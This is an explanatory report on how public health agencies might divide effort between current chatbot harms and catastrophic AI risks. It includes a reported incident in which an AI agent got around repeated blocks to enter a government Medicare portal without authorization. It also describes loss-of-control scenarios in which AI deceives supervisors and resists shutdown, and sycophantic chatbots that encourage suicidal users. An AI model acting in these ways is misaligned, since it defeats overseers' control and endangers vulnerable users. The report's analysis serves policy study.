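# How public health agencies can weigh everyday AI harms against catastrophic AI risks

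## What public health agencies do, and the two kinds of AI risk they face

Public health agencies are the government departments and international bodies that work to prevent disease, injury and early death across whole populations. They face two different problems from artificial intelligence (AI). Some people have come to harm while using AI products already on the market, and some researchers fear that more capable systems could cause millions of deaths, for instance by helping someone engineer a virus. Staff and money assigned to one problem are usually unavailable for the other, so agencies have to decide how much each deserves.

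Jay Varma, a physician and epidemiologist, put this choice to public health readers in February 2026, after a researcher who had worked on reducing the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, Varma wrote that an extinction-level event is improbable today, "but low is not zero". He was most worried at that moment about AI's effect on mental health and suicide, and had in mind companion chatbots, which are designed to simulate friendship, intimacy or emotional support. Some users, including minors, tell these chatbots that they are thinking of suicide, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that the conversations led to deaths. California passed a law on such chatbots in 2025. Varma concluded that agencies must address the everyday harm and prepare for the catastrophe at the same time.

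He does not clearly favor either side. He thinks AI can help health departments analyse their data and run better immunization programs. He has led outbreak responses in Asia, Africa and the United States, and he still expects the next pandemic to come from an animal virus, though he adds that his assessment changes daily. So his call to address both kinds of risk "simultaneously" does not depend on believing that an AI disaster is close. It also leaves open how an agency should divide its effort. An agency that gives 99% of its effort to chatbots and 1% to engineered viruses is addressing both at once, and so is an agency that splits its effort evenly. The arguments for and against simultaneous action depend on details that a short column could not settle.

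Richard Armitage, a general practitioner who also teaches at the University of Nottingham, wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025) that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could learn independently, solve problems of any kind and perform at or above the human level across many domains. Armitage contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which handles one task or a few and cannot apply what it has learned to a new field.

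Armitage divided the threat in two. In misuse, people deploy the AGI to do harm by attacking hospital records, spreading false health information, or getting help with biological and other weapons. In misalignment, the system's own goals differ from human values. He imagined an AGI that is assigned to control infectious disease and quarantines everybody, and, worse, one that seeks power, resists shutdown and deceives the people supervising it.

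Part of this account is now out of date. In 2025 Armitage classed all existing AI systems as narrow and said they had little or no autonomy. By October 2026, his *AI for dummies (like me)* (Armitage, 2026) used "narrow" for things like spam filters and chess engines, and described the leading models as general-purpose and AI agents as able to plan and act with little human input. He still held that AGI does not exist, and noted that people disagree about how near it is. For a health agency, a system's label probably matters less than its abilities, because a system could help someone alter a pathogen without matching humans at everything.

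Armitage's claim of neglect was somewhat too strong as a description of the medical literature. Two years earlier, an international group of doctors and public health experts had called AI an existential threat in *BMJ Global Health*, as Axios reported in *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023). *Global health in the age of AI* (Faerron Guzmán, 2024) had cited existential risk as a reason for the global health community to take part in AI's development. The journal version of Armitage's argument, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025), makes the milder claim that very little had appeared.

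Public health institutions seem to focus on the AI tools used in their own field. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, examined the exercises in which the World Health Organization (WHO) explores possible futures. Tucker rarely found AI described there as a superhuman or existential danger, but often found discussion of the technical limits, ethics and governance of particular healthcare tools. *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health*, a commentary by a Chicago health department official and a British academic (Ige and Fakuade, 2026), uses "AI risk" to mean the risk that an agency's own software will be biased, opaque or wrong. That is a real concern, but an agency could answer every question on the commentary's checklist and still have no view on companion chatbots or engineered viruses.

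By the autumn of 2026, the silence was ending. An expert commission listed 17 catastrophic threats to health between now and 2100, two of them with "extinction potential", according to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026). The Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *ШІ та ядерний конфлікт назвали загрозами вимирання людства до 2100 року* (2026), attributed the list to a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* and named the two as AI and nuclear conflict. In September, Armitage and two other physicians founded a campaign, which they described in *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, 2026). Its one-sentence statement closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many technology leaders signed in 2023, but replaces "the risk of extinction from AI" with "severe harm from AI", a phrase broad enough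 to cover much of what worries Varma.

### What the agencies do

*Artificial Intelligence in Public Health*, a 2026 literature review, adopts a common definition of public health as preventing disease, prolonging life and promoting health "through the organized efforts of society". Unlike a doctor treating a patient, an agency works on a population, most of whom are not ill and will never know that it did anything. Healthbeat's *How AI can help public health agencies improve screening, prevention, and treatment* (2025), a guest essay on the American system, lists the main tasks as assessment, policy development and assurance of services. The essay adds controlling important infectious and chronic diseases and supporting mothers and children. Four activities matter for setting priorities.

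The first is surveillance, the routine collection and analysis of data on disease, injury and death. Doctors and laboratories report certain diagnoses, registrars record causes of death, and epidemiologists search these records for increases that need explaining.

Prevention is the largest part of the work that the public sees, and includes vaccination, screening, advice on smoking and suicide prevention programs.

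An agency's power to regulate depends on its mandate, which is what the law allows and requires it to do. A city health department can typically close a dirty restaurant. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe medicine off the market, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mostly investigates, advises and funds. WHO coordinates and recommends, but it cannot force governments to comply.

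The last function is preparedness, which means keeping plans, staff, laboratories and stockpiles ready for emergencies that may never come. Preparedness is hard to defend at budget time because in most years it has no visible return.

Local, national and international bodies divide these activities differently, and they work under constraints that are not specific to AI. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison and Evans, 2026) describes public health as typically short of resources at every level. Ige and Fakuade add that its leaders work with incomplete information, competing priorities and political scrutiny.

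Public health agencies have dealt for decades with both frequent small harms and rare large ones in the case of influenza. Seasonal influenza returns every winter and kills hundreds of thousands of people worldwide in a typical year, mostly the old and the frail. Agencies count cases, promote vaccination and update the vaccine, for which WHO recommends strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Pandemic influenza is rarer. It occurs when a new strain to which few people have any immunity spreads around the world, as happened in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, while the 2009 pandemic killed roughly as many as an ordinary season. Governments prepare for the next pandemic by stockpiling antiviral drugs, writing plans and monitoring the strains that circulate in birds and pigs.

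No serious health official proposes to give up either the winter influenza vaccine or pandemic planning for the sake of the other, which supports Varma. But AI differs from influenza in at least two ways that weaken the comparison. Planners can roughly estimate how often to expect an influenza pandemic because there have been four in about a century, but no similar record exists for catastrophes involving AI. Seasonal and pandemic influenza also share a biology, so a laboratory that tracks winter strains is well placed to notice a new one. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal teenager and a virus designed with AI's help have much less in common, so an agency cannot assume that work on one will help with the other.

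### Everyday, catastrophic and existential

An **everyday harm** is an injury, illness or death linked to AI systems already in use, affecting people one at a time. For example, a teenager tells a companion chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encourages the teenager where a counsellor would have got help, and the teenager then attempts suicide. "Everyday" refers to how the harm occurs, not how serious it is for the person or the family. This report uses "linked" rather than "caused" because the teenager may have been in danger before the first conversation.

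A **catastrophic risk** is the chance of an event that could kill very large numbers of people. This report sets the threshold at 100,000 deaths for convenience, though an event that killed 90,000 would also be serious. The most common example in public health is an engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that people made or altered and then released. Varma explains that AI might contribute to one because genome sequences and laboratory protocols are already public, and a model that can understand the scientific literature and solve technical problems may lower the skill a person needs to use them.

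An **existential risk** is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The usual example is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop them. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 article, describes loss of control of an AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. In that scenario, a highly capable system, which need not be malicious, has goals slightly different from ours. It treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people survive.

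An agency has a practical reason to keep the last two apart. Most catastrophes would leave survivors whom a stockpile or a trained laboratory could help, but an extinction would leave nobody to treat. The doctors who founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980 made this argument about a nuclear exchange and concluded that prevention was the only suitable response.

Some events fit none of these terms. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had entered a government portal for Medicare statistics without authorization. The agent had been assigned to research public medical spending, and it got around repeated blocks. According to Armitage and his co-founders, officials do not believe it reached any personal information. No report suggests that the intrusion injured anyone, so it was not an everyday harm, and it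 was plainly not a catastrophe. An agency might still treat such an incident as a trigger, meaning an observable event, agreed in advance, that changes how the agency divides its effort.

### Expected deaths

Analysts compare frequent and rare harms using expected deaths, which are the probability of an event in a given year multiplied by the average number of deaths across its possible outcomes. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people has 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same as an everyday harm that is certain to kill 1,000 people a year.

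Catastrophe: 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

Everyday harm: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

The expected number of deaths is the same, but the two problems would feel very different to the agency's staff. At a 1% chance per year, a director who serves for ten years has about a 90% chance of never seeing the catastrophe (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Over the same ten years, the everyday harm kills 10,000 identifiable people, whose families may write to the newspapers. An agency with no explicit method for weighing the two could easily drift towards focusing on the everyday harm.

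Because the estimate is averaged over the possible outcomes, a small disagreement about the worst case can change it more than a large disagreement about everything else. Suppose the 1% splits into a 0.9% chance of 100,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 10 million. The first part contributes 900 expected deaths a year and the second contributes 10,000, for a total of 10,900. The chance that anything happens is still 1%, but the total is almost eleven times as large, and over 90% of it comes from the less likely outcome.

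Equal expected deaths do not justify equal spending, either. An agency should budget by marginal value, the harm prevented by the next dollar or staff position, rather than by the total size of the problem. If it knows how to prevent half of the everyday deaths but cannot affect the catastrophe, its next dollar should go to the everyday harm, and to the catastrophe if its abilities were reversed. The sources of the numbers also matter, because in practice the 1,000 might be an imperfect count, while the 1% would be someone's judgement.

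An agency that wants to get from here to a budget has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Which AI risks fall within its mandate, and which it should leave to other bodies.
2. How much harm AI is doing now to the people it serves.
3. How likely a catastrophe is, and how many people it might kill.
4. How to compare a harm it can at least partly measure with one it can only estimate.
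5. Whether to act on both at once or to take one first.
6. Which measures to adopt, and whether any of them would reduce both risks.
7. How to divide staff and money, and which triggers would make it change the division.

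## Sorting AI risks and deciding which are the agency's job

Researchers and journalists often sort AI risks into "near-term" and "long-term". These labels are a poor basis for deciding which risks a health agency should pay to address from this year's budget and which it should leave for later. They don't reliably indicate when a harm will arrive, and they are irrelevant to whether the agency could do anything about it.

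### What the two labels mix together

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that people who study AI's effects on society use "near-term" and "long-term" with shifting meanings, sometimes within a single definition. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Because the first definition depends on dates and the second on technology, the same issue can satisfy both if advanced systems arrive quickly.

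Prunkl and Whittlestone split the distinction into four dimensions:

- capabilities: whether the harm comes from AI systems that already exist or would need much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects fall on society now or far in the future
- certainty: how well people understand the harm, as opposed to speculating about it
- extremity: how large the harm could be

All four are matters of degree. They are also correlated, since the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative, which is probably why two labels seemed to be enough.

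Confusing how soon a risk might arrive with how extreme it would be has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a 2016 exchange in which Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Etzioni had answered a claim about extremity with a point about timing. A health director who dismisses engineered pandemics as "long-term" may be doing the same thing.

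Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are inaccurate even as descriptions of timing. Bias and discrimination, the standard near-term issues, will be around for the foreseeable future, while failures to control AI may cause significant harm within a decade, if they have not already. Bristow and colleagues also think the labels are insulting, because "near-term" can suggest that people who care about present harms are short-sighted, while "long-term" lets people who focus on future risks see themselves as visionary. These connotations matter in an agency where the suicide prevention team and the pandemic team have to share a budget.

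Experts no longer treat the most serious risks as distant, either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms over the five years to late 2030. The five risks the experts rated most severe included dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

### Whether the harm can be undone

Prunkl and Whittlestone mention irreversible effects but do not treat reversibility as a separate dimension. A health agency probably should. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) treats irreversible harm as ethically more serious because nobody can repair it or compensate for it. By that standard, a suicide is as irreversible as an extinction, which is true for the person who died but does not help much with planning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the idea to humanity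 as a whole to separate existential risks from other catastrophes. An agency therefore has to assess reversibility for both the people harmed and society.

For society, the answer is a probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a simple formula for any route to permanent loss that runs through a catastrophe:

Chance of permanent loss = chance of the catastrophe × chance that the catastrophe proves permanent

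Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 1% chance of being permanent. The chance of permanent loss from it is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Preparedness mostly reduces the second probability, the chance that the catastrophe is permanent. If that probability is close to 1, as some people fear it is for loss of control over AI, the agency is left with prevention, and very little of that work is medical.

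### Eight risks on five questions

The table rates eight risks on Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions and on reversibility. The ratings are judgements, and someone with different views about AI progress would change several of them.

| Risk | When could it happen? | What AI does it need? | How certain is it? | How large could it be? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot responds badly to a suicidal user | Now | Current chatbots | Families link deaths to chatbots; the cause is often disputed | One person at a time | Not if the person dies |
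| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusions | Now | Current chatbots | Doctors have described cases; nobody knows how common they are | One person at a time, sometimes with others nearby | Often, with treatment |
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | Now | Current chatbots | Errors are well documented, injuries less so | One person at a time, though one error can reach many users | Depends on the injury |
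| A biased algorithm misjudges who needs care | Now | Simple statistical software is enough | Well documented for particular systems | Thousands of patients per system | The software, yes; the missed care, often not |
| Data centres pollute the air | Now, with some illness years later | None in particular, only heavy computing | The pollutants' effects are well established; AI's share is harder to work out | Everyone downwind, each at slightly higher risk | Emissions can stop, but chronic disease often remains |
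| Criminals use AI to attack hospital computers | Now | Current models; better ones increase the threat | Attacks are certain; AI's part in any one is often unclear | One hospital, or a whole region | Hospitals usually restore their systems; some patients may not recover |
| Someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic | Any year | Perhaps current models, perhaps better ones | No known case; experts disagree | Thousands to many millions of deaths | Society would probably recover |
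| People lose control of AI | Unknown | More capable systems than those on sale, by an amount nobody knows | No precedent; experts disagree | Up to everyone | Possibly never |

Only the top three rows and the bottom one fit the usual labels comfortably.

Hospital cyberattacks don't fit neatly under either "near-term" or "long-term". They already happen, but a single attack can close emergency departments across a region in one afternoon, whereas chatbot harms arise in separate conversations. The 2017 WannaCry attack made English hospitals cancel thousands of appointments, and it did not require AI. Better AI models could let less skilled criminals carry out such attacks more often, or against many hospitals at once. Treating this risk as near-term would lead an agency to plan for ordinary incidents and overlook a regional attack, while an agency that treated it as long-term would do nothing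 this year.

People who sort AI risks into near-term and long-term tend to overlook that present technology can have very long-lasting effects. Biased algorithms may be an example. A 2023 commentary by public health lawyers, published by Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, recalls a 2019 study of software that referred patients for extra care. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be referred, because they had historically spent less on health care for lack of access to it. The software involved no advanced AI, but Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices of this sort, repeated through many systems over many years, could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

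An engineered pandemic could start in any year, possibly with tools that already exist, and it would do most of its damage within months or a few years. People call it a long-term risk because it has never happened and sounds like science fiction. It differs from the chatbot cases in its size and uncertainty, but neither is a reason to postpone work on it.

These differences affect how a risk should be handled. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organization based in Beijing, bases responses on urgency and consequences. It recommends quick response and containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that accumulate slowly. For risks with consequences that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment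 and keep a way to shut the system down. Suicide risk from chatbots would fall into the first category, air pollution into the second, and engineered pandemics and loss of control into the third. But no health department tests AI models before their release, and few could, so an agency can sort a risk correctly and still be the wrong body to deal with it.

### The mandate test

Saeri and colleagues break responsibility for a risk into three parts: who can address it, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The World Internet Conference would divide the work according to each body's actual control over AI systems, its access to information and its ability to respond. For a health agency, these come down to five questions:

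1. Does the law give the agency power to act?
2. Do its staff have the right expertise?
3. Can it get the data it needs, and check them?
4. Does it have a measure that would change the outcome?
5. Is another body better placed?

An agency does not need a good answer to every question. A legislature can fix poor answers to the first two with a statute and a budget, and it can often order companies to hand over data. The fourth question, whether an effective measure exists, matters most because a legislature cannot create such a measure by law. The AI researcher Andrew Ng raised this question in a well-known dismissal of advanced AI risks. He compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot, and asked how anyone could work on such a problem productively. His objection has merit where nobody can name a useful measure.

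Ng's objection is weak in the case of an **engineered pandemic**, because much of the useful work is ordinary public health, which no other civilian body is better placed to do. In most countries the law already lets health authorities require reports of dangerous infections, trace contacts and isolate patients, though several American states narrowed those powers after COVID-19. Health agencies' epidemiologists already investigate outbreaks using surveillance data from laboratories and hospitals, and they can respond before they know where a virus came from. Testing, isolation and vaccination can work against engineered viruses as well as natural ones, although someone might design a pathogen to escape existing tests or vaccines.

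Before a pathogen is released, AI companies decide what their models will explain about viruses, DNA manufacturers decide which orders to fill, and police and intelligence services look for people who want to release one. A health agency can tell them which pathogens worry it most, but it has little control over what they do. It therefore makes sense for the agency to treat detection and response after a release as its core work and mainly advise on prevention.

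**Loss of control** is a poor fit for a health agency on nearly every question. A typical agency cannot inspect an AI model or order a company to switch one off. It employs few people who could judge whether a system is deceiving its developers, and the companies hold the relevant data. It has no treatment or vaccine to offer. Saeri and colleagues note that a body may be well able to address environmental harm but poorly able to address misaligned AI, and most health departments largely fit that description. Their experts assigned the greatest responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A health agency is part of a government, but usually not the part with authority over software.

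That leaves an agency with a small role. It can make sure hospitals and laboratories could keep working if their computers failed, a precaution the threat of cyberattacks already justifies. It can also tell ministers and the public what a failure to control AI would mean for health, as doctors once did about nuclear war.

The result is uncomfortable because the risk with the largest possible death toll gets almost none of the agency's effort. This is defensible only if another body is doing the work, so an agency should check that its country has an AI regulator before leaving a risk to one. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

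Responsibility for most of the other risks in the table is also shared between agencies. Cybersecurity agencies are better than health agencies at keeping criminals out of hospital networks, but less able to move patients when an attack succeeds. Environmental regulators usually issue the permits for a data centre's generators, and a health department can supply estimates of the resulting illness. Medical device regulators can act on some biased algorithms and some bad medical advice, but their rules may not cover a general chatbot that answers medical questions. The chatbot risks are the hardest to assign because health agencies know a great deal about suicide but have almost no authority over the companies involved.

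### Maryland's chatbot bill

Maryland faced this problem in early 2026. House Bill 952, which Delegate Jason Buckel introduced on February 5, would have required companies that offer companion chatbots to adopt a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis line. The companies would have had to report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, a unit of the state health department, on their protocols, methods of detecting suicidal thoughts and number of referrals. The office would have compiled and published the data. Violations would have fallen under the state's consumer protection law, which the Attorney General's office enforces.

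In a March 3 letter, the Maryland Department of Health (2026) told legislators that it shared their goal but that the bill gave the office duties "outside its core mission and expertise". The office works on suicide prevention strategies, crisis intervention and community support. Health Secretary Meena Seshamani wrote that it has no expertise in judging whether companies comply with a law. It would have no power to make companies report, and no register of chatbots to help it identify those that hadn't. If it published the reports anyway, incomplete or even fraudulent figures would look reliable. The department estimated that the work would require three new staff and cost $400,000 a year, which the bill did not fund.

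The legislature's analysts had already rejected a similar estimate. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), dated February 27, gives the health department's earlier figure as 3.5 positions and about $382,700 a year. The analysts replied that the bill gave the department no regulatory or enforcement role, and that existing staff could do what it did require, which was to receive the information and post it on a website.

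The House then expanded the job. The amended text, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 952* (2026), required companies to set up complaint systems, review each complaint within three days and send the results to the Office of Suicide Prevention, but still gave the office no power to enforce anything. The House passed the bill by 123 votes to 4 on March 21. Five days later the Maryland Department of Health, which had previously only offered information, opposed the bill. It called the bill a "significant unfunded mandate" and said that reports to this office were unlikely to give legislators the information they wanted or minors the protection they needed. It still estimated that the work would require three staff and $400,000.

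The bill went no further. Its official history, the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2026), lists no Senate action after a committee hearing on March 26. The session ended on April 13, and bills that missed the deadline have to start again the following year, as McQueen (2026) reported in the *AFRO* newspaper. The bill's failure doesn't show that the health department stopped it, since others also found problems with the draft. In *(Maryland) H.B. 952*, the privacy group EPIC supported the need for a law but called this draft ineffective and likely to expose the state to lawsuits. Hanna Abrams of the Attorney General's Consumer Protection Division, which would have enforced the law, supported it "in concept" but asked for several changes, such as letting people other than users file complaints (Abrams, 2026).

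The department and the analysts were estimating the cost of two different jobs. The analysts were right that the bill as introduced required little more than collecting reports and posting them on a web page, but the department was right that this would not be very useful. Referral counts are hard to interpret even when companies report them honestly, because a company that detects more suicidal users will report more referrals and may look worse than a careless competitor. Interpreting the counts therefore requires staff to ask each company how it counts.

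California's experience suggests that the cheap version is at least possible. In *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the state's chatbot bill, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reports that the state health department said its existing staff could collect and publish similar data. The draft the department assessed also required independent audits of the chatbots, which would have met part of Maryland's objection about verification, but the final law does not include them. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) shows that California kept the annual reports to its Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) describes another bill under which the office would also receive companies' policies on users in crisis from 2028.

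Oregon avoided deciding which AI risks are its health authority's job. The amended text of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) removed a duty to report to the authority and required companies to post their reports on a public website instead. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This arrangement costs the health authority nothing, but it gives no public body the job of reading the reports.

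Under the mandate test, Maryland's department had a good case for refusing to police companies, because it lacked the power and the expertise. The Attorney General's office had the legal power and an interest in the subject. Using that office would also have cost money, since it told the analysts that it needed a lawyer and a technologist at about $326,000 a year. But a consumer protection lawyer cannot easily tell whether a chatbot's method of detecting suicidal thoughts is clinically sound, or whether the referrals help anyone. The Office of Suicide Prevention is the natural place to find people who can judge both.

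US car safety regulation is a precedent for placing enforcement outside the health agency while keeping the health expertise. When Congress decided to regulate car safety in 1966, it created a new agency outside the health service, and its first head, William Haddon, was a public health physician. An equivalent law in Maryland would require companies to report to the Attorney General, who could penalize them for false figures. It would also pay the suicide prevention office to set the clinical standards and interpret the results. The main danger is that each office assumes the other is in charge. Saeri and colleagues warn that even well-understood risks persist when responsibility is diffuse, so the law would have to name one office as the lead.

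Lack of money is a weaker reason to refuse than lack of authority, because $400,000 is less than seven cents for each of Maryland's roughly six million residents. The better objection is that the office might prevent more deaths by spending the money on crisis counsellors. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether it would, which depends partly on how many people chatbots are harming.

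## Measuring the harm AI does now

No health agency knows how many people chatbots are harming. Most published figures are counts of other things, such as distressed people who use chatbots or news stories about harm. To estimate preventable deaths, epidemiologists first count the people exposed to a possible cause. They then count the harm among those people and estimate the attributable share, which is the fraction of the harm that would not have happened without the exposure. For chatbots, the evidence on exposure is decent, the evidence on harm is weak, and there is almost none on the attributable share.

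### Who is exposed

Around half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). The Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health, published on November 20, 2026, reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The Food and Drug Administration had still not authorized any chatbot for that purpose.

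The most widely quoted number on suicide comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap somewhat. OpenAI gave only percentages. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week for suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 for psychosis or mania.

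No newer count seems to have replaced these. Two professors were still using the 1.2 million figure in July 2026, in the Tampa Bay Times' *GenAI can contribute to suicidal desires*. They described it as the number of people who talk to ChatGPT about "suicidal thoughts or mental distress", which is a much broader group than the one OpenAI counted.

The figure measures how many people in serious trouble talk to ChatGPT each week, but not how many of them got worse because of it, and some may have received good advice. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a valid yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

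It could also be wrong by a lot in either direction. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a system looking for rare conversations has to accept some false alarms if it is to catch a useful share of the real ones. It did not publish either error rate, so take some invented ones. Suppose that 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, really show signs of suicidal planning. The system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everybody else:

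Correct flags: 0.80 × 800,000 = 640,000

False flags: 0.0007 × 799,200,000 ≈ 559,000

Total: about 1.2 million

In this example, the system is right about more than 99.9% of people who are not suicidal, but nearly half of its flags are mistakes. It also misses 160,000 people in danger.

People don't always volunteer such thoughts, which biases counts from chat logs downward. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied users of Sona, a chatbot built to support wellbeing. The app gave 624 adults a standard depression questionnaire, and 81 of them (13%) reported recent thoughts of hurting themselves or being better off dead. In a second group of 650 people, all with at least mild symptoms, 133 screened positive on the questionnaire, but automatic monitoring of the group's conversations over the next 30 days produced only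 50 alerts for suicidal thoughts. The questionnaire picks up much milder thoughts than the planning that OpenAI counted, so 13% and 0.15% measure different things. The gap still suggests that chat logs capture only part of the suicidal thinking among users.

OpenAI released more reassuring figures in October 2026, reporting that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). But the average is the wrong statistic if the danger lies in very long conversations. Even a share just under 2% would be almost 20,000 of every million teenage users.

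### Counting cases

Most of what the public knows about chatbot harm comes from the press. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports of people who had a mental health crisis around the time they were using a chatbot. They found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Among the 61 articles whose outcome they could classify, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalization. The outcome was fatal in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

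The fractions do not show that chatbots are deadlier for children, because they count articles, so a death covered by ten outlets counts ten times as much as a death covered by one. Lawsuits also shape the sample. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a suit. Because families sue over deaths and reporters write about the suits, a teenager who dies is far more likely to enter the data than one who feels worse for a month and then recovers.

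The evidence in the articles was thin too. Reporters relied mostly on chat logs and screenshots, and only one article drew mainly on police or medical records. Just four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. Chung and colleagues describe their work as a study of news coverage that cannot verify the events. It is probably most useful as a guide to what researchers should look for. Where the articles described the pattern of use, people had often used the chatbot for months, and it had most often played a friend or companion.

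*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 95 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health and 90 from others who knew such a person, mainly relatives and partners. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%), most often grandiose ones. About 23% of the accounts described intensive use. Because the survey asked for stories of harm, the 55% figure does not measure the risk to an ordinary user. Some of the second-hand accounts came from ex-partners, who may not be neutral witnesses.

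Hospital records are a better source because a hospital at least knows how many patients it treated. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the electronic records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for "AI psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that appear or get worse in connection with a chatbot. The study aimed to find out how common it is, who the patients are and what part the chatbot played. Earlier work was mostly case reports, opinion pieces and simulations, plus one Danish analysis.

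A search like this can find chatbot use only if a clinician asked about it and recorded the answer, so it probably misses cases. It can also include cases in which the chatbot did no harm. People with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time, including radio and television, and a patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending secret messages might have believed the same about a television newsreader in 1975.

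Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that the early stages of psychotic illnesses tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood, the same ages at which people use generative AI most. We would therefore expect many first episodes among young chatbot users even if chatbots were harmless, so the fact that a patient had never been psychotic before does not by itself show that a chatbot contributed.

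The same review covers depression and anxiety in adolescents. The evidence is mostly cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured chatbot use and symptoms at a single moment. They found that the two went together, but such data cannot show which came first. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence more consistently shows distress leading to chatbot use than the reverse. They also report that the link with poor mental health is strongest when people use chatbots for company or comfort and mostly disappears when they use them to learn.

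This counts in the chatbots' favor, but one study of dependence cannot rule out that chatbots make a small number of very ill people much worse. Some experimental evidence supports a mechanism. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them, and Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a quarrel. Months of this would plausibly harm somebody who is developing a delusion, but nobody has measured how much.

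### Testing the product

Researchers can also test chatbots directly, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 test of five leading chatbots. The researchers used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had already rated by how risky they would be to answer. They asked each question 100 times through the ordinary website and 100 times through the interface that other companies use to build their own apps.

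On the riskiest questions, the chatbots answered directly 4.6% of the time through the websites and 24.8% through the developer interface. For the next level of risk, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%. A teenager who confides in a video game character might therefore be talking to a chatbot that passes safety tests on its maker's website but answers risky questions more often in the game. Rates in real apps probably fall between the two, since most developers add their own instructions and the test used none.

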